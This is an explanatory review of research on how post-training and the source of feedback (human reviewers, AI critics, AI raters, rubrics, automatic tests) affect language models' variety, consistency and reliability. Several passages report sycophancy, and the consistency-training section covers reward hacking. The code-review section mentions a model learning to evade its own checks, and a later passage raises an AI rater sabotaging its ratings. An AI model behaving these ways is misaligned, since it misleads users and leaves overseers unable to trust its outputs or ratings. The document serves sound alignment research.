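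Other work attributes the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA's questions, all the answers sampled after alignment training had essentially the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can increase or reduce variety. Some models start out more varied than the text they should imitate and others less, and fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. An earlier controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training affected different kinds of variety, one in the predictions for each token and the other in complete outputs.

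The composition of the training data probably explains much of the disagreement. The OLMo results are again weak evidence about human reviewers, since so much of the training data came from language models.

### When variety helps and when it harms

On school maths problems, the base OLMo 3 model was right on 56% of single attempts and the Think model on 93%. But with 16 attempts per problem, every model in the study got at least one right answer on 94% to 97% of the problems. Much of the variety that training removed was wrong answers, which helps someone who asks once. Losing variety can matter to developers who sample many solutions and keep the best, because near-identical solutions give them little to choose from.

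A request for fiction has many good answers. A language-model judge favoured the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the post-trained models' stories were less varied. Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from the post-trained models were about as varied as 2.6. As a result, a thousand readers get versions of the same few stories. The sameness is easy to miss because the Think model's stories used more varied wording than before. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

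Instruction following falls between these cases. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates variety lost by removing wrong outputs from variety lost among correct ones. On IFEval, 83% of the loss was among responses that satisfied the prompt's constraints. On a set of short programming tasks, the share lost among correct responses was 38%.

When a model's answers to questions about values vary little, everyone gets much the same perspective. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts from the PRISM ratings dataset. Its answers to the same prompt were similar in subject and phrasing, but they still contradicted one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was incoherent.

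Raising the sampling temperature, which gives less probable tokens a better chance, does little for novelty and more often makes text incoherent, according to research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges other texts. A model's own style therefore doesn't reliably predict which style it would reward.

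### Rewording the question

Zhou and colleagues, whose *Nature* paper found that later models avoid fewer questions, also tested models on different natural phrasings of the same question. Larger and more heavily trained models were less sensitive to phrasing, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Users can't assume that a model will answer even an easy question reliably however they phrase it. The study doesn't isolate human feedback as the cause of the change in either avoidance or sensitivity to phrasing.

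Developers can reduce this sensitivity without any preference comparisons. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) studies SFT on decision-making tasks. When every training example used the same instructions, the model relied on their surface form and did badly when the instructions changed. Varying the instructions largely fixed the problem, and adding written reasoning helped the model with harder tasks. With both, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

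This also qualifies Kirk and colleagues' result on unfamiliar requests. Their RLHF model may have done better partly because the SFT model had learned from a narrow set of prompts. Comparing RLHF with an SFT model trained on more varied prompts would better show what the human comparisons added.

### Long conversations

Users often give their requirements a few at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received all the instructions at once. Their best attempts became only a little worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts grew much wider. Models often guessed at missing details, produced a full answer too early and then relied on it when the real details arrived.

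This differs from yielding to a user's mistaken belief, since nobody in these conversations had to say anything false. Human feedback could have contributed if reviewers preferred immediate answers over clarifying questions. The study can't test that explanation because it compared finished assistants, not checkpoints from before and after preference training.

### New versions and different users

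A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still give worse answers to some people who relied on the old one. Suppose an update corrects ten wrong answers out of 100 and makes eight right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by two points, but 18 answers have changed. Consistency between versions is desirable only for answers that were already right.

Each new round of human feedback can change a model's answer to the same question, but so can anything else in an update, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. To measure the effect of the feedback alone, a developer would have to retrain the same model with only the reviewers' comparisons changed.

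Two people using the same version can also see it fail at very different rates. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a concept from the study of traditional software, the operational profile, which describes how often a user makes each kind of request. A user's overall chance of failure is the average of the failure rates for each kind of request, weighted by how often that user makes it. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of letters and 20% of tax questions. Someone whose requests are 90% letters and 10% tax questions will see it fail 3.8% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the rate is 18.2%.

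Zhao also points out that related tests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. This applies to repeated sampling, where 16 nearly identical answers to one question reveal little about the next question. His paper is a research agenda with an illustrative customer-support example and no experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether human feedback makes reliability more or less equal between users.

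### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving equal answers to equivalent prompts. In its general form, it minimises:

L = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting request x, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures the difference. The training is cheap because it needs no correct answers. But a model that wrongly answers "Toronto" to every wording of the question about Canada already has a loss of zero, so the training does not correct it.

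One version works like this:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21.
2. The researchers rewrite the prompt so that the user suggests a wrong answer, 14.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its answer from step 1 in reply to the prompt from step 2.

If the model correctly answered 7 in step 1, it learns to ignore the user's mistake, but if its answer was wrong, it learns to repeat the error in more situations. A related method matches the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, on the two prompts. In other versions, the model picks the most probable of several responses or revises its draft, then trains on the result.

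In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first gave each model one of four faults. To produce one of these, sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which the user's answer to a maths problem was right and the model confirmed it. Afterwards the models also confirmed wrong answers, 77.6% of the time on average.

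Consistency training reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 111 of 175 runs, but it reduced sycophancy in only 43 of 174. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is stable and persists when the prompt changes, while reward hacking takes many forms and is more easily disrupted. Earlier work had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but those experiments started with ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were usually sound.

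Selection among the model's responses may be part of the cause. As a control, the researchers trained models on each model's single most probable response, without choosing among candidates or revising it, and average sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. Training on revised drafts raised it by 7.8 points. The evidence is not strong, since only one method differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison.

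Sycophancy still rose when the researchers used a separate reward model, the Skywork model that came top in RewardBench 2, to choose responses. The average increase was small, at 1.5 points, but sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

### Did post-training protect the instruct model?

Across five of the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruct version. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects a model against this increase.

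The two versions differ by all of Meta's post-training, including SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. A model trained on many demonstrations of how to handle a maths question might resist the change without any preference training.

The starting rates could also explain the difference. The base version's rate rose by 19.8 points, so its average starting rate was at most 80.2%. If the instruct version already confirmed 99% of wrong answers at the start, its rate could hardly rise. This is possible because the average starting rate across all the models was high and the rates varied widely.

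At most, post-training kept consistency training from making the instruct model more sycophantic. It had not made the model immune to sycophancy, because the model had already learned to confirm wrong answers before consistency training began. Across the 70-billion-parameter base and instruct models together, sycophancy rose by an average of 8.2 points, though this figure comes from only ten runs.

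Africa and Mani advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards, even in a model trained with RLHF. Retesting makes sense whether or not RLHF explains the difference between the two versions.

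## Assisting or replacing the human reviewer

Consistency training needs no reviewers, but it gives a model no information about which answers are right. Developers have changed the source of feedback in four ways to make it better or cheaper than feedback from unaided reviewers.

| Source of feedback | What goes in | What comes out | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with an AI critic | A response and a model's list of possible errors | A human rating or comparison | Which criticisms to accept and how good the response is |
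| AI rater | Two responses and a written principle | A comparison, often as a probability | The principles |
| Rubric | A response and a list of weighted criteria | A score | The criteria and their weights |
| Automatic check | A response and a test or known answer | Usually a pass or fail | The tasks and what counts as passing |

### A critic for code

The 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* found that reviewers noticed more flaws in a response when a model suggested some. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. Their model, CriticGPT, takes a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on the problem in each.

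To train a model to critique code, OpenAI needed code with known errors. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, described each one, and tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the new critic with PPO. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

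On code containing ChatGPT's errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

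A critic can find more bugs by making more claims. Suppose its first four comments identify three real bugs and the next six identify one more. Making all ten comments catches four bugs instead of three, but raises six false alarms instead of one. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without CriticGPT.

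OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training responses that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another reviewer read the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the first group contained only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But it suggests that a critic can direct reviewers to doubtful ratings.

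McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the improved ratings, which would have been expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own and make the resulting assistant worse.

### When a false alarm costs too much

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole repository and run code. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, these abilities helped it catch more serious problems while raising fewer false alarms. They wanted the reviewer to report findings that maximise:

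P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 15 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance loses 6 minutes, so the software shouldn't show it.

No engineer has to read the false alarms during training, and Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker to catch more errors. However, a model that optimises too strongly for such a checker may learn to write overcautious code. OpenAI therefore treats training checks and the reviewer that engineers use as separate problems.

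Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. These rates show that engineers often found the comments useful, but a change doesn't prove that there was a bug, and the rates don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, OpenAI also watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks.

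### When reviewers follow the assistant

Assistance can make reviewers worse if they can't tell good advice from bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using human judgements only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

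The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work. Search results and quotations from web pages raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not significantly lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Only the version with quotations and no verdict significantly improved overall accuracy.

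The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw this evidence. Some of the two-point gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The combined system then reached 90.3% with unaided raters, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

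Tests on other tasks have found the same tendency to follow bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where an AI had low confidence, raters adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three people with a Claude Sonnet model on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deceptive behaviour and unsafe plans. The groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0%. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, the share of Sonnet's errors that they corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their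 overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, because they did better on questions that Sonnet had answered correctly.

On two of the datasets, the assistant lacked the search tool that the comparison version of Sonnet had, which may explain part of the decline. The study also compared groups of raters without establishing that the assistance caused the difference. Even so, a developer who measured only assisted reviewers' overall accuracy would miss a large loss in their ability to correct the assistant. A reward model trained on their judgements could then learn the assistant's mistakes as if they were human preferences.

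### AI raters and written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. The training has five steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful responds to a harmful request, such as one for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its response according to a written principle and rewrites it. It repeats this with other principles.
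3. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
4. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle.
5. Developers train a reward model on these choices together with human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

People still compared responses for helpfulness and wrote the roughly ten principles. The researchers say they chose these principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

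Crowd-workers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on human judgements of harmlessness. But the experiment changed the instructions as well as the source of the judgements. In Anthropic's earlier data, reviewers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, while the crowd-workers evaluating the new assistant had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Human reviewers might have produced a similar improvement if they had followed the new principles. Even so, the method lets a developer change a principle and generate new comparisons without hiring reviewers again.

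Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback more directly. They started all their policies and reward models from the smallest PaLM 2 model, and trained the reward models on choices made by either humans or a larger PaLM 2 model. The larger model compared each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the results. If it gave response A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the reward model learned from a preference of 0.7 for A.

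The table shows how often human evaluators preferred the first model's responses.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The table shows no statistically significant differences between human and AI feedback. On prompts meant to test harmlessness, evaluators considered 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of feedback was no better than using human feedback alone.

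The AI rater agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of the pairs of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. The researchers tested the AI rater only on pairs where a person had expressed a strong preference, so this comparison makes it look better than it was. Its best agreement was about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

An AI rater's agreement with people also predicts the final assistant's performance only imperfectly. The smallest AI rater agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the model trained on its choices beat the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not significantly less often than the model trained with the large rater. In a separate test of two policies, however, the one trained on labels that agreed better with people won more often.

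### Biases that more labels do not remove

If one reviewer likes long answers and another likes short ones, some of their biases cancel out when a developer combines their choices. A single AI rater may favour length in every comparison, so collecting more of its choices only helps the reward model learn the bias. Repeating a comparison with the responses in reverse order can correct a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for length.

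According to research cited in *PromptOps* (2026), AI raters can prefer a response because of its position, its length or the model family that wrote it, and using a more capable rater doesn't by itself eliminate these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in models that judge text and images, and length was a bigger problem than position. A rater's preference for its own style is a particular concern when it and the policy come from the same model family, because training may then reward the policy for sounding like the rater.

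Strong AI raters have agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that agreement varies with the task and the people's expertise. It cites a study in which two small AI raters gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Another cited study found that a panel of small models from different families could follow human ratings better than one large model.

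Agreement with human reviewers doesn't prove that an AI rater is good either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that people are an unreliable standard because they have their own biases and struggle to assess long or complex responses. If most reviewers miss a false claim, an AI rater that catches it will appear less accurate. Liu and colleagues describe one compromise that combines many AI labels with a few high-quality human ones and uses the human labels to correct the AI rater's bias.

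### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A general principle such as "be helpful" leaves a rater to decide what matters for each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead uses a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An expert can write the criteria, and a model then judges whether a response meets them. One simple reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

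Suppose a user asks whether to give a limping dog ibuprofen, and the model replies, "No, ibuprofen can poison dogs. Ask your vet about the limp, and give it aspirin in the meantime."

| Criterion | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends contacting a vet | 3 | 3 |
| Explains what to do if the dog has already swallowed some | 2 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 |
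| Total | 11 | 9 |

The reward is 9/11, or 0.82. But aspirin can also harm dogs, and no criterion covers it. A safer reply, "Speak to your vet before giving any medicine", gets only 4/11, or 0.36, if the rater decides that it doesn't specifically advise against ibuprofen. The expert could add a criterion that deducts 7 points for recommending another human painkiller, which would reduce the first reply's reward to 0.18. A rubric therefore makes the reward's omissions easy to see and correct, but somebody still has to notice them.

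The model applying the rubric can make mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which yes-or-no checklists improved agreement with people. It also cites studies in which AI graders gave essays lower marks than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked. Uniform strictness does little harm when training compares responses to the same prompt, because it lowers all their scores equally, but penalising minor errors does more harm if some kinds of response contain more of them.

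Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that based rewards on known answers for closed problems and on rubrics for open questions. The combination produced better results than either kind of reward alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalise a faulty step that a check of the final answer would miss. OpenAI applied the same idea earlier when it used written rules to reward GPT-4 for proper refusals.

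### Tests and known answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, so neither a person nor a language model has to judge it. Lambert describes the reward as exact, unlike the learned approximation used in RLHF, and says the main challenge is generalising to other tasks.

The reward is exact only for what the check measures. Suppose a model is prompted to write a program that finds the median of a list, and the two tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]. A program that returns the middle item without sorting the list passes both tests, but given [3, 1, 2], it returns 1 instead of 2. The person who wrote the tests has accidentally rewarded a program that works only on sorted lists.

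The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes such checks as generally low in noise but limited to subjects where correctness can be established externally. They can cover some of an agent's actions, such as whether it changed the right file, but not most of what people want from advice. If someone asks whether to leave a job and retrain as a nurse, a program could check the course fees in the response, but not how much weight to give the person's savings, family or dislike of their current work. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't show whether the advice was good, because nobody would know how the other choice would have turned out.

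Tone raises a similar problem. A program can check that a condolence letter is under 150 words and spells the dead person's name correctly, but people may disagree about whether it is warm or intrusive. A developer can ask an AI rater to judge this or put "warm but not intrusive" in a rubric, but the reward still depends on a judgement.

### The same model with different feedback

Few experiments train the same model on different kinds of feedback and then test its factual reliability. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on summarizing posts, the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details that the model trained on AI feedback did not, such as saying the poster was 20 when the post gave no age. The model trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote less fluently. When people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote them, the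 differences were not significant. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that either source of feedback causes more hallucination.

Automatic checks can improve accuracy on the tasks they cover, as Wen and colleagues' perfect reward did. Their effect on other facts is less predictable. In a 2025 comparison, the reasoning models that became less accurate on factual questions included those trained with reinforcement learning alone. But in Becker and colleagues' 2026 tests, the share of OLMo 3's claims that were supported rose after RLVR. Training on checkable tasks evidently doesn't always make models less reliable on facts, but these models differ in too many ways to show when it does.

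Lee and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. A written principle might reduce it, because Claude 2's reward model chose less sycophantic responses when researchers added a request for truthful answers. But an AI rater that learned from human preferences may also have learned to favour agreement. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on human choices, another on AI choices and a third on rubric scores for the same prompts, then measure how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged.

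Changing the form of human feedback may matter less than changing its source. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed HelpSteer3 and found that simple choices contained most of the information needed to recover reviewers' combined preference, while scores and written comments added little. This is partly because a choice already states a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why reviewers disagreed.

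### Whether people are the weak link

Shi and colleagues write that the person checking AI output is "fast becoming the weak link". Good evidence supports this for tasks with a correct answer that takes time or expertise to find. Contractors missed bugs that CriticGPT caught, and an AI fact-checker was more accurate than the raters at DeepMind. McAleese and colleagues add that models will keep improving at such work, while human intelligence will not.

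But people can be less accurate on average and still be useful. In Shi and colleagues' tests, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini's errors. A human answer therefore offered more chances to correct a model than a second model's answer. The methods they tested mostly failed to identify when to use the human answer.

The same paper says oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". Jain and colleagues go further and argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. They also argue that an AI rater might one day sabotage its ratings, so people need an independent way to check it.

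The argument from definition works for what people want, but not for whether a response provides it. A reviewer who wants a working program may choose a broken one because it looks tidy. Software that finds the bug helps that reviewer get what they already wanted. The software can't settle whether the program should favour speed or readability if users disagree. A developer who writes a test for speed makes that decision for them.

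Principles, rubrics and tests give a few people's decisions much more influence. A badly chosen principle can affect every comparison an AI rater makes, whereas a careless human reviewer may spoil only some comparisons. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Constitutional AI* and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders develop future principles and adapt them to where and how people will use the model.
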